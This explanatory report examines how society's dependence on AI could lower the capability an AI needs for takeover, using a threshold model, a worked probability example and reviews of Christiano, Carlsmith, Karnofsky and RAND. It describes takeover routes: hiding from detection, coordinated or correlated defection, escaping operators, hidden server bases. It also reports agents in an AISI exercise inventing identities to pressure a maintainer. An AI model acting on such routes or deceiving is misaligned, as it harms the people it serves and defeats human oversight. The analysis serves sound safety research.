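# How dependence on AI could lower the capability needed for AI takeover

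## What AI takeover and gradual loss of human influence mean

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future that humans cannot take back. Gradual disempowerment is a slower possibility, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because AI replaces them in the roles that gave them that influence. This happens without anyone planning to seize power. The two may be connected, since a society that has handed its offices, factories and armies to AI might be easier to overpower than one that still runs them itself. Researchers have mostly treated them as separate dangers, however, and much of the writing on takeover assumes an AI far more capable than any human.

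### Misaligned AI and takeover

Takeover scenarios usually start from a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers do not write a modern system's goals directly. They train it on data and feedback, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The system may also learn the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

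A more worrying case came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone; it did so to complete its task. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and safety filters off, and its staff could not tell to what extent the agent believed the situation was fictional. This is evidence that a current system will deceive strangers in pursuit of a goal, but it falls far short of an attempt to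 take power.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sets out the usual argument for why a misaligned AI would try to take over. Money, computing power and technology help with almost any goal, so a system that chooses its actions to advance some goal has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. As Kasirzadeh (2024) retells it in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the AI might eliminate people because they could deactivate it, or turn their bodies into paperclips. The AI in this example has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could disempower all humans if it tried.

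Losing control of an AI takes more than the AI having a bad goal. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The environment includes how critical the systems the AI touches are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what its operators authorise it to do. An AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks. Dependence on AI mainly affects this third condition. Every power grid, payment system or weapon that people hand over to an AI extends its reach before it has done anything hostile.

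### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason they give is that people deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think the larger reason is that the institutions cannot function without people and so have to look after them reasonably well.

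Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms produce what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn mostly because firms need their work. If AI does that work instead, workers by default lose that income, and what they want has less influence on what the economy produces.

The state needs taxpayers, which gives it a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or stand aside while a government falls. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their citizens, as an example of what happens when a state needs taxpayers less. Citizens there take less part in politics, and rulers buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A government that lived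 on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position, and if AI also staffed the police and the army, it would no longer need the human guards that oil-funded rulers still depend on.

Ideas have depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, a harmful idea can keep spreading despite the damage it does to people.

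This can happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that keeps humans in every decision loses ground to a rival that does not, and states face the same pressure from other states. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, sometimes well before the machines can do so. Remedies in one area can do harm in another. For example, if the state supports people who can no longer earn a living, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. People might grow richer while their influence over decisions shrinks towards nothing, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them.

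The argument has an obvious gap, which its proponents partly acknowledge. Nobody has ever seen a state or an economy that did not need people, so how much being needed protects people has to be inferred. Rentier states are the closest test, but only a partial one. Others dispute the gradual loss of influence itself. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios leave out the opposition people would mount. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to the paper, accepts that people could lose power without any AI setting out to take it, but considers this much less worrying than AI that does seek power.

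### How erosion could end in sudden loss of control

The idea that a slow loss of human influence might end abruptly is older than the term "gradual disempowerment". Christiano's two-part essay *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early statement of it.

The first part, which he calls "going out with a whimper," concerns measurement. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure over short periods, but much of what people care about is hard to measure. Police forces can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and companies can raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people notice such gaps and correct the measures, but as the systems grow more complex, the corrections become too hard for human reasoning and AI takes over that work too. People may keep getting richer throughout, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone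 wrong.

The second part adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training favours whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well to get it, so developers cannot use good training results to tell it apart from an honest one. Testing for good behaviour may only teach such systems to look well behaved. At first these systems make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails visibly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears. People may handle these small failures so well that they never see a medium-sized one, which would have warned them.

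Eventually society reaches a point where, in the essay's words, it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning many automated systems failing or defecting at about the same time. Until then, influence-seeking systems have a reason to cooperate with existing institutions, because those institutions would survive to reward or punish them. After that point, the systems do better by preparing for the aftermath of such a failure. Christiano expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Such a shock may be the first time society cannot recover, and it also pushes automated systems into conditions their training did not cover. Some fail, their failures disrupt others, and frightened people fail too. Afterwards, capable influence-seeking systems remain, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

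Dependence on AI could make takeover easier without any AI becoming more capable, because people would become less able to cope without it. The AI systems involved in a crisis may have been just as capable a year earlier, when people could still have coped without them.

In a quieter version of takeover, police forces, bureaucracies and armies become automated, and leaders come to control them only through a long chain of machinery. One day a military commander issues an order and it is ignored. The commander can respond only through the same machinery, so the response may fail in the same way. One commenter on the essay complained that its phrasing leads readers to overlook the physical force involved, since any serious army would by then consist of robots.

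In the essay, Christiano doesn't estimate how much dependence would be too much, and he grants that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. He also assumes that AI spreads widely through society before the crisis. He thinks that if progress were fast enough, events would look more like the older picture, in which one powerful system surprises its makers.

Kasirzadeh states the general idea as an explicit "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She contrasts this with the "decisive" view of AI catastrophe, an abrupt event caused by a superintelligence. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged media have wrecked public debate, and attackers use household devices as entry points. Then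 an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts bring down already unstable markets, distrust hinders a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

This scenario ends in a collapse that need not leave an AI in charge. It is relevant to takeover because its middle step, the loss of resilience, would help a deliberate attacker as much as it would worsen an accident. It is less clear how permanent the damage would be. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That supports the claim that a shock can spread quickly, but it does little to show that people could not rebuild. The scenario remains a thought experiment, which she would like others to refine with simulations.

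### When AI gains power, do humans lose it?

Bales argues that AI can gain power without people losing it, because "power" has two meanings. "Power-to" is the capacity to do things, and one party can gain it without others losing anything. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients are better off too. "Power-over" is the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, someone must lose. The standard argument that AI will seek power is about power-to, so a further step is needed to conclude that humans will be disempowered.

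He distinguishes two forms of it. An AI might control people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Or it might take resources that they need, or use its own resources to reshape the world in ways that leave them worse off. People may suffer domination, where AI exercises illegitimate control over them; incapacitation, where they can no longer build decent lives; or disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its say in where civilisation goes. Disenfranchisement is the closest of these to AI takeover, but people could still live well under it. Humans might keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there while AI systems decided what happened in the rest of the galaxy.

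Both routes have demanding conditions. Controlling people is worthwhile only for an AI strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Force must also serve the AI better than trade. Taking nearly all resources makes sense only for an AI whose goals are vast in scale. Bales considers the case for such extreme assumptions speculative and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

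One condition on his list, that humans voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems, does look easier to meet in a dependent society. Gradual disempowerment would largely satisfy it before any conflict began. The effect of dependence on an AI's motives is harder to predict. People who can no longer resist are easier to control, but an AI has less reason to control them if it neither needs them nor sees them as a threat.

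### The question

People could permanently lose their influence without an AI takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful say over civilisation's direction, though it cautions that dependence does not necessarily lead to this outcome. Well-behaved AI might not prevent this loss of influence. In an online discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commenter speaking for Kulveit and his co-authors argued that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve collective problems such as an arms race. The commenter added that whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together is an open empirical question.

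The link from gradual loss of human influence to AI takeover has had less attention. In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a participant writing as one of its authors conceded that the paper does not develop this link much, and said they were interested in the subject in good part because they thought it raised the risk of takeover. The commenter was stating a belief and did not establish how large the effect is.

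In this report, *prior erosion* means the gradual disempowerment that has already happened by the time an AI attempts a takeover. Does prior erosion let an AI succeed that would have been too weak to take over from people who still ran their own society? If so, how much weaker could it be?

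## How the capability needed for takeover depends on the society

How capable an AI must be to take over depends partly on the society it would have to overcome. The online reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The world became harder to dominate in this example, but it might become easier again if dependence on AI first erodes society's ability to resist.

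Older writing on AI risk had little need to consider how the capability needed for takeover depends on the society. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Whether a country still had engineers who could run its power stations by hand would hardly matter against such an AI, but it might matter a great deal against a weaker one. Carlsmith adds that it is also much less straightforward for a weaker AI to decide whether to attempt takeover at all.

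### The takeover threshold

The takeover threshold is the lowest AI capability at which an attempt to take over a given society would probably succeed. Success depends on the AI's own capability (*C*), handed-over assets (*H*) and human resistance (*R*). Handed-over assets are the money, machines, weapons, access and authority that people have already given AI systems to use. Human resistance is people's combined ability to notice a takeover attempt, stop it and recover from it.

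The chance of success, *P*(*C*, *H*, *R*), rises with capability (*C*) and assets (*H*) and falls with resistance (*R*). If "probably" means a better than even chance, a society's takeover threshold is the lowest *C* at which *P* exceeds 0.5, given that society's *H* and *R*. More assets or less resistance can therefore lower the threshold even if the AI stays the same.

These quantities have no agreed units, and even capability consists of different skills, only some of which an AI may need. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent in every domain if it was good enough at something crucial, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. He writes that how good it would have to be is "a highly contextual question". For example, the level of biological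 attack capability that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. Authority can also substitute for superior ability. Sotala points out that whoever has the authority to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

However, starting a world war is different from taking over. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a position from which an AI could cause a global catastrophe, which he defines as at least ten million deaths. Taking over the world may be much harder than devastating it, so an AI that could do enormous damage to a dependent society might still be far below the capability needed for takeover.

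The threshold is also gradual. Any takeover attempt has some probability of success, so successive AI systems may have better and better odds without there being a single moment when one first becomes able to take over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* illustrates this with an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, a change in the society makes the most difference to an AI with intermediate odds, and little difference to one that is almost certain to fail or succeed. The curve is only an illustration and has not been fitted to data.

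### Gaining assets and losing resistance

Most of what makes an AI powerful in practice lies outside the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that an AI's power depends on its cognitive capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination with other systems and the surrounding institutions. A system of limited ability can have large effects if people deploy it widely or put it in a critical role.

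Prior erosion can increase the assets handed over to AI or reduce human resistance, and the two differ in whom they help and how easily they can be reversed. Suppose a port lets an AI direct its cranes and customs checks. That AI gains a means of acting, but an AI elsewhere gains nothing unless it can break in or make a deal. The port can also, at least in principle, withdraw the AI's access. Suppose instead that the port's staff forget how to unload a ship without AI. This helps any attacker, including human saboteurs and AI systems with no role at the port, and it makes accidents worse. Training new staff may take years. But the lost skill doesn't give an attacker a means of acting, so an AI with no access to the outside world could not exploit it.

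Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives an extreme example of handing assets over to AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In what he calls a sudden robot coup, people have already built armies of autonomous robots, and the AI systems that run them turn against their owners. This would not take very superhuman capabilities, because the AI systems would not have to build an army or defeat one.

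The gradual weakening of society that Kasirzadeh describes is a loss of resistance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar loss in people, which it calls enfeeblement. It forecasts that, across whole societies, each decision to rely on AI will make acting without it a little harder, until people have lost too many skills and social arrangements to practically go back, even if they come to see the danger. It does not specify how much reliance would be too much.

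Resistance has several components, and each can erode separately. To interrupt a dangerous system, people have to see what it is doing, find the parts responsible, have someone with the authority to act, and be able to isolate those parts. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains, they also need another way to keep essential services going. An organisation may have the legal right to switch a system off, and physical access to it, yet hesitate because it has no workable alternative. It lacks fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, equipment and stocks that can keep an essential service running without AI. Extra copies of the same AI would not help, since they could share its fault and would also have to be switched off.

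Assets and resistance do not always change together. An air force that added AI-piloted aircraft but kept all its human pilots would hand over weapons without losing much resistance. Resistance can also fall without a handover of assets. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a company but is in control of it, because its advice has never been wrong and nobody will risk their job by going against it. Replacing soldiers with robots gives the AI weapons and also removes people who might have refused an order.

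AI can also make a society harder to attack, for example by finding security flaws or detecting intruders, as long as it works for the people who deployed it. Whether using more AI lowers the capability needed for takeover therefore depends on what people hand over to it, what they stop being able to do themselves, and whether the AI systems that protect them continue to do so.

### The "state of vulnerability"

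Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which society is exposed before anything has gone wrong. In this state, an advanced AI has, or could obtain by itself, enough capability and access to resources to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it.

Like Bengio and colleagues, they separate an AI's capabilities and tendencies from its surroundings, which they divide into three extrinsic factors. The *deployment context* is what an AI is for and where people use it. An AI that transcribes old military documents and one that helps select targets are both in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities an AI has for affecting the world, such as the technical means to send email. *Permissions* are what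 it is authorised to do with them. For example, an AI might be able to reach a social media site but only be allowed to read it. In AISI's July 2026 exercise, live internet access was the affordance that let agents reach real people.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on extrinsic factors because people can already observe and restrict what a system may do and where. They base their recommended limits on deployment on the three factors. But researchers do not agree on which capabilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, what smaller skills make up those capabilities, or what level of each would be dangerous. The expert consensus in 2025, as Stix and colleagues understood it, was that existing capabilities were not enough.

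Society could become vulnerable to AI takeover in two ways. People might put advanced systems into critical roles because they misjudge the risk, accept it for the sake of the benefits, or fear falling behind competitors. Or an AI might get around its restrictions and acquire access that nobody meant it to have. Prior erosion is an example of the first way. Sotala sketched a version of it in 2018, in which people know that letting AI systems make the decisions is risky but carry on because the systems are profitable and so much now depends on them.

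A catalyst then turns vulnerability into loss of control. The catalyst could be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, in which a system stops working as intended. They conclude that a society this vulnerable would probably lose control sooner or later, because nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance. This conclusion is stronger than their argument supports. Even if some malfunction is nearly certain eventually, most malfunctions might be small enough to contain, and people might use the time before a serious one to make themselves less vulnerable.

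The state of vulnerability also covers more than being within reach of a takeover. The paper defines loss of control as anything from severe but containable damage to human extinction, and leaves human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain. A malfunction that blacks out a continent would count, even though no AI would be in charge afterwards. The paper's three factors mostly describe what an AI can access and is permitted to do, which corresponds to handed-over assets. They cover people's declining skills only indirectly, for instance when a high-stakes setting leaves little time to respond. A society could keep every AI permission the same for ten years and still become easier to overpower because the people who knew how to manage without AI had retired.

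### When it is too late to intervene

Greenblatt proposes calling an AI "takeover-capable" once plausible interventions on known human-controlled institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. Making the situation clear to the world could still change the outcome before that point, but even aggressive intervention by several governments or companies might come too late afterward.

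An AI could meet this definition in two ways. First, it might be able to take over by itself, with institutions unable to stop it. Secretly running inside an AI company would not qualify if outsiders could defeat the takeover attempt by forcing the company to improve its security. Second, a group of people could use the AI to seize power almost immediately and then resist any intervention, though this would not be an AI takeover as such.

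In the same online discussion, another participant asked what plausible intervention could stop China from eventually taking over if no other country could build powerful AI. Greenblatt answered that he was counting a delay as successful prevention. This makes the definition easier to apply, but an AI may then count as not yet takeover-capable even if institutions can only postpone a takeover.

Dependence matters to this definition because of the word "plausible". Imagine a government that could disconnect a suspect AI today and have civil servants do its work by hand for a few months. Ten years later, the AI is no more capable, but the civil servants have gone and disconnecting it would stop pensions, hospital admissions and tax collection. The government still has the power to order the disconnection, but if it could no longer plausibly do so in time, the same AI might have become takeover-capable.

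### One AI or many

A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to disempower all humans by trying, and one AI or many can have it. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, and dependence on AI affects each differently.

An AI has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI. Carlsmith treats many copies of a model as a single agent if they share an origin and work towards the same outcomes in the world. Dependence makes a unilateral advantage easier to gain if a single AI, in this sense, comes to run much of what society needs. This could happen even if a thousand companies each choose an AI separately, because they may all choose the same one. But dependence on a variety of systems could make this advantage harder to gain, because an AI acting alone would have to get past all the other AI systems guarding networks, banks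 and weapons.

A group of AI systems has a *coordination* advantage if they could take over by acting together and are able to do so. Dependence probably has its clearest effect here. Carlsmith argues that people may need AI to protect themselves from AI, such as a cybersecurity system to stop an AI hacker, an overseer to check the work of an AI assistant they cannot understand, or an automated army to face another automated army. Each of these makes it harder for one AI to take over alone, but together they give AI systems as a group more and more power. If the protective systems joined the AIs they were meant to guard against, people would have little left to oppose them with.

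AI systems might nevertheless be unable to coordinate, for example because people could monitor every channel between them. Humans, and ordinary software whose behaviour they can verify, could also do some of the guarding. Carlsmith is mostly thinking of superintelligent agents, which he expects would be hard to stop from coordinating. Weaker agents would presumably be worse at conspiring unnoticed, so to take over they would need people to have handed them more control.

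AI systems have a *short-term correlation* advantage if humans would lose power when a number of these systems all sought power within a short period, each for its own reasons. The systems would not need to communicate. This would be very unlikely if they had to act at exactly the same moment, but less unlikely over days or weeks. A war or natural disaster could give many systems a better chance of success at the same time. One visible attempt could also prompt others, because it weakened society or because other systems sought a share of the gains. Dependence makes this advantage more likely by putting more systems in positions where their defection would do harm, and by leaving people with fewer alternatives when several fail together. Carlsmith considers it harder to avoid than a coordination advantage because cutting the links between AI systems would not prevent it.

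With a *long-term correlation* advantage, people lose even if the uncoordinated attempts are much further apart. That position would be worse for people but is easier to avoid, because they have time to notice each attempt and recover from it. Dependence uses up that time by slowing recovery. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI escapes its operators every six months and people need four months to shut it down and repair the damage. They recover before the next escape. If deskilling (losing the ability to do a task unaided after machines have taken it over) stretches recovery to nine months, each escape comes before people have recovered from the last one, and the losses add up even if the escaped systems are no more capable than before.

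### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show how the parts of the model combine. The same AI attempts a takeover in two societies, one that still runs itself and one that depends heavily on AI. It has to succeed at four stages.

| Stage | Self-reliant society | Dependent society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain control of important systems | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Stay unnoticed for long enough | 0.1 | 0.5 |
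| Defeat attempts to stop it | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Keep control permanently | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All four | 0.0002 | 0.081 |

Multiplying the chances of success at the four stages gives 1 in 5,000 for the self-reliant society and about 1 in 12 for the dependent one. The second is roughly 400 times higher because dependence multiplies the chances at the four stages by nine, five, three and three.

The example also shows that changes in assets and resistance reinforce each other. Suppose the first stage depends only on handed-over assets and the other three only on human resistance. Changing only the assets would raise the AI's overall chance of success to 0.18%, and changing only the resistance would raise it to 0.9%, but changing both would raise it to 8%.

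Multiplying is correct if each figure is the chance of passing a stage once the AI has passed the earlier ones. If someone estimates each stage separately and treats them as independent, the result can be too low, because the same advantage may help at several stages. An AI that had compromised the network used by the police, the power companies and the army could both hide in it and obstruct the response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that safeguards which look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications or infrastructure, so their number matters less than what they depend on.

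In the extreme case, whatever gets the AI through its hardest stage also gets it through all the others. The probability of takeover then equals the smallest figure in the column, which is 0.1 for the self-reliant society and 0.3 for the dependent one. Both probabilities are much higher than the ones found by multiplication, but dependence now makes takeover only three times as likely, instead of 400 times.

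The result can also be too high, because success at one stage may make the next one harder. For instance, seizing a power grid would alert people who hadn't noticed anything before. If this reduced the AI's chance of defeating attempts to stop it in the dependent society from 0.6 to 0.1, the result would fall from 0.081 to 0.0135.

Multiplication also assumes that the AI has to pass every stage, but an AI that officials trusted completely might not need to hide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects to multiplying risk factors as a general rule, because a single zero then makes the whole risk zero, which has to be justified for each route. The factor of 400 comes from the chosen numbers and the assumption of independence, neither of which is based on data.

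### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who worry about dependence on AI may mean any of three claims, which need different evidence: that the same AI becomes more dangerous, that a weaker AI becomes capable of takeover, or that more AI systems become dangerous at once.

In the worked example, the same AI's chance of a successful takeover rises from 1 in 5,000 in one society to 1 in 12 in the other. That increase would be alarming, but the AI would still probably fail in both societies, so it is below the takeover threshold in both. To have an even chance of getting through four equally difficult stages, it would need a chance of about 0.84 at each.

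Even as a society grows more dependent on AI, a single obstacle could keep the capability needed for takeover from falling. Suppose a country automates almost everything but keeps its nuclear weapons under purely human control, and only a vastly superhuman AI could get around them. A takeover would still require an AI that capable, even if dependence made every other step easy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is cautious for a similar reason. It rejects the idea that only a superintelligence could be dangerous, but adds that a system's importance does not show that a moderately capable AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. Showing that would take a credible account of the whole route to catastrophe, including why people could not recover. If the capability needed for takeover does fall, a capability limit that was safe when regulators set it could become unsafe later without any change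 to the limit or the AI.

The number of systems that are dangerous at the same time could rise in two ways. The threshold could fall far enough to include models less capable than the most advanced ones, including some that anyone can download. Or the threshold could stay the same while companies gave more of the systems above it the access they needed to attempt a takeover. The number of dangerous systems matters because each might make an attempt. If ten systems each had an independent 0.081 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 57%. If each had a 0.0002 chance, it would be 0.2%. Real attempts would probably affect one another. A failed attempt could make people more vigilant and leave the others with little chance of success, or it could cause a crisis in which the next one succeeds.

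## Takeover with and without prior dependence, step by step

In a society that uses AI for plenty of work but could manage without it, a misaligned AI would have to acquire almost everything it needed for a takeover. Engineers can run the power stations by hand, bank staff approve large payments, and soldiers hold the weapons. Every computer the AI runs on belongs to someone who can switch it off, so it first needs computing power that is safe from shutdown. It also needs money, and people who will rent buildings, move equipment and keep quiet about it. It needs enough physical force to overcome the police and the army, or a way to stop them from using force. Finally, it has to keep itself running, because chips wear out and power stations need fuel and repairs.

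*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a longer list of routes to power. Besides computing power, money, human labour and destructive capacity, it includes hacking, secrecy, social influence, new technology, improvements to the AI's own abilities, coordination between copies, and control of automated infrastructure. Carlsmith wrote the list partly to show how many obstacles an AI could face. An AI that outperforms any single employee may still be weaker than a government or a large company with good technology, including AI that does what people want. How useful hacking skill is depends on the defences in place at the time. Developing weapons or making chips takes laboratories and factories, which are hard to hide, and a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars.

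The entry on infrastructure depends most directly on what people have handed over. Other things being equal, Carlsmith expects automated factories, vehicles, weapons and power grids to be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need human labour. In the self-reliant society, an AI that broke into a power company's network would still have to deal with the operators, who could ignore its commands and work the controls themselves. Without operators, it would only have to deal with the software. But Carlsmith also expects a more automated world to be better than the world of 2021 at detecting and restraining misbehaving AI.

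### Winning by numbers

An AI no cleverer than a skilled person might still obtain all of this if there were enough copies of it. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued this in his 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He compares the danger to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. He imagines a first human-level AI that can do more or less anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore supply

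10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years.

That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so their number might quickly reach the billions.

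The result is sensitive to both assumptions. If training took a tenth as much computation and each copy needed ten times as much to run, there would be about 3 million copies instead of 300 million. Karnofsky chose his figures from the range in a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra to fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. He notes that the report's central estimates, which put its arrival later, would give even more copies.

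Training runs are still much smaller than he assumed. The largest one listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train xAI's Grok 4. If a human-level AI took that much computation to train and each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same amount would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. But training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach 10³⁰ operations a little under five years after Grok 4.

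A company could also use far more computing power than its largest training run took. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, and about half of the computing power it used that year went to running models for customers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates how many people's work the company's models could do, based on GPT-5's output of about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. Measured against the speed of human thought, that output equals the work of about 80 million people. The的estimate falls to between 2.4 and 24 million if it is based instead on how much text GPT-5 needs to finish software tasks that take a person a working day. Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval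 from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Karnofsky's number is therefore at the top of the range for one company in 2025, and the estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Newer models cast doubt on his assumption that running an AI is cheap, because they reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3, at its highest setting, cost about $3,000 per task on one reasoning test. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) argues that a vast population of copies becomes much less plausible if the first human-level AIs are that expensive. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calculates that an AI needing 100 times as much computing power per copy can start with only 1% as many copies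 and might cost more than the human workers it could replace.

Commenters on the first of these pieces replied that companies use expensive reasoning to train cheaper models, so the high cost might not last. Prices have so far fallen, as they suggested. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The first AI able to do the hardest human jobs might still be expensive for a while, which would give people some time to study it before many copies were running.

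Karnofsky assumes from the start that the AIs share the aim of overthrowing humanity and coordinate to achieve it. Without that assumption, numbers alone would not make the copies dangerous. His argument lowers the skill each AI needs, but it doesn't show that a weak AI population could win, because hundreds of millions of copies working together are a far more capable opponent than one copy.

### AI everywhere or hardly anywhere

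People could still switch off the servers that all these copies run on. In Karnofsky's account, how the AIs might prevent this depends on how widely people have deployed them.

He expects people to put AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, with AI systems taking part in high-level company decisions, driving vehicles and perhaps flying military drones. The AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, much as revolutionaries avoid early attacks that would fail. But if their plan became obvious too soon, people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs therefore need an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies might acquire it for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's own data centre while appearing to do its work. If they already operated a lot of military equipment, defending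 some territory could be fairly straightforward.

Alternatively, people might restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computing power. Karnofsky considers this more dangerous in many ways. He describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. One AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people, earn money and rent more machines. It might look like an ordinary trading firm to outsiders, and few other AIs would compete with it for server space.

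This is consistent with the idea that dependence makes takeover easier, because the scenario combines little use of AI with abundant computing power that anyone can rent. A society could avoid depending on AI and also keep track of who rents large numbers of chips. The escaped AI also starts with much less, only a few stolen servers, and must be good enough at hacking, business and deception to grow from there. Karnofsky assumes it has skills like those of unusually well-paid scientists, engineers and traders. A less skilled AI might never get past the first few servers, whereas in the world of mass deployment people would already have given it servers, customers and machines to operate.

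Today's world has some features of both scenarios. Companies are deploying AI widely, yet Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Others may be using the rest, so an AI might have to outbid or deceive them to get it.

### RAND's study of extinction

The most systematic study of what an AI would need considers human extinction, a harder goal than takeover. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, published it in 2025, and Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would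 try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The RAND team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it fired every warhead in the world, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. The team could not rule out engineered pandemics, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Deliberately releasing very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

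From these scenarios the team derived four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

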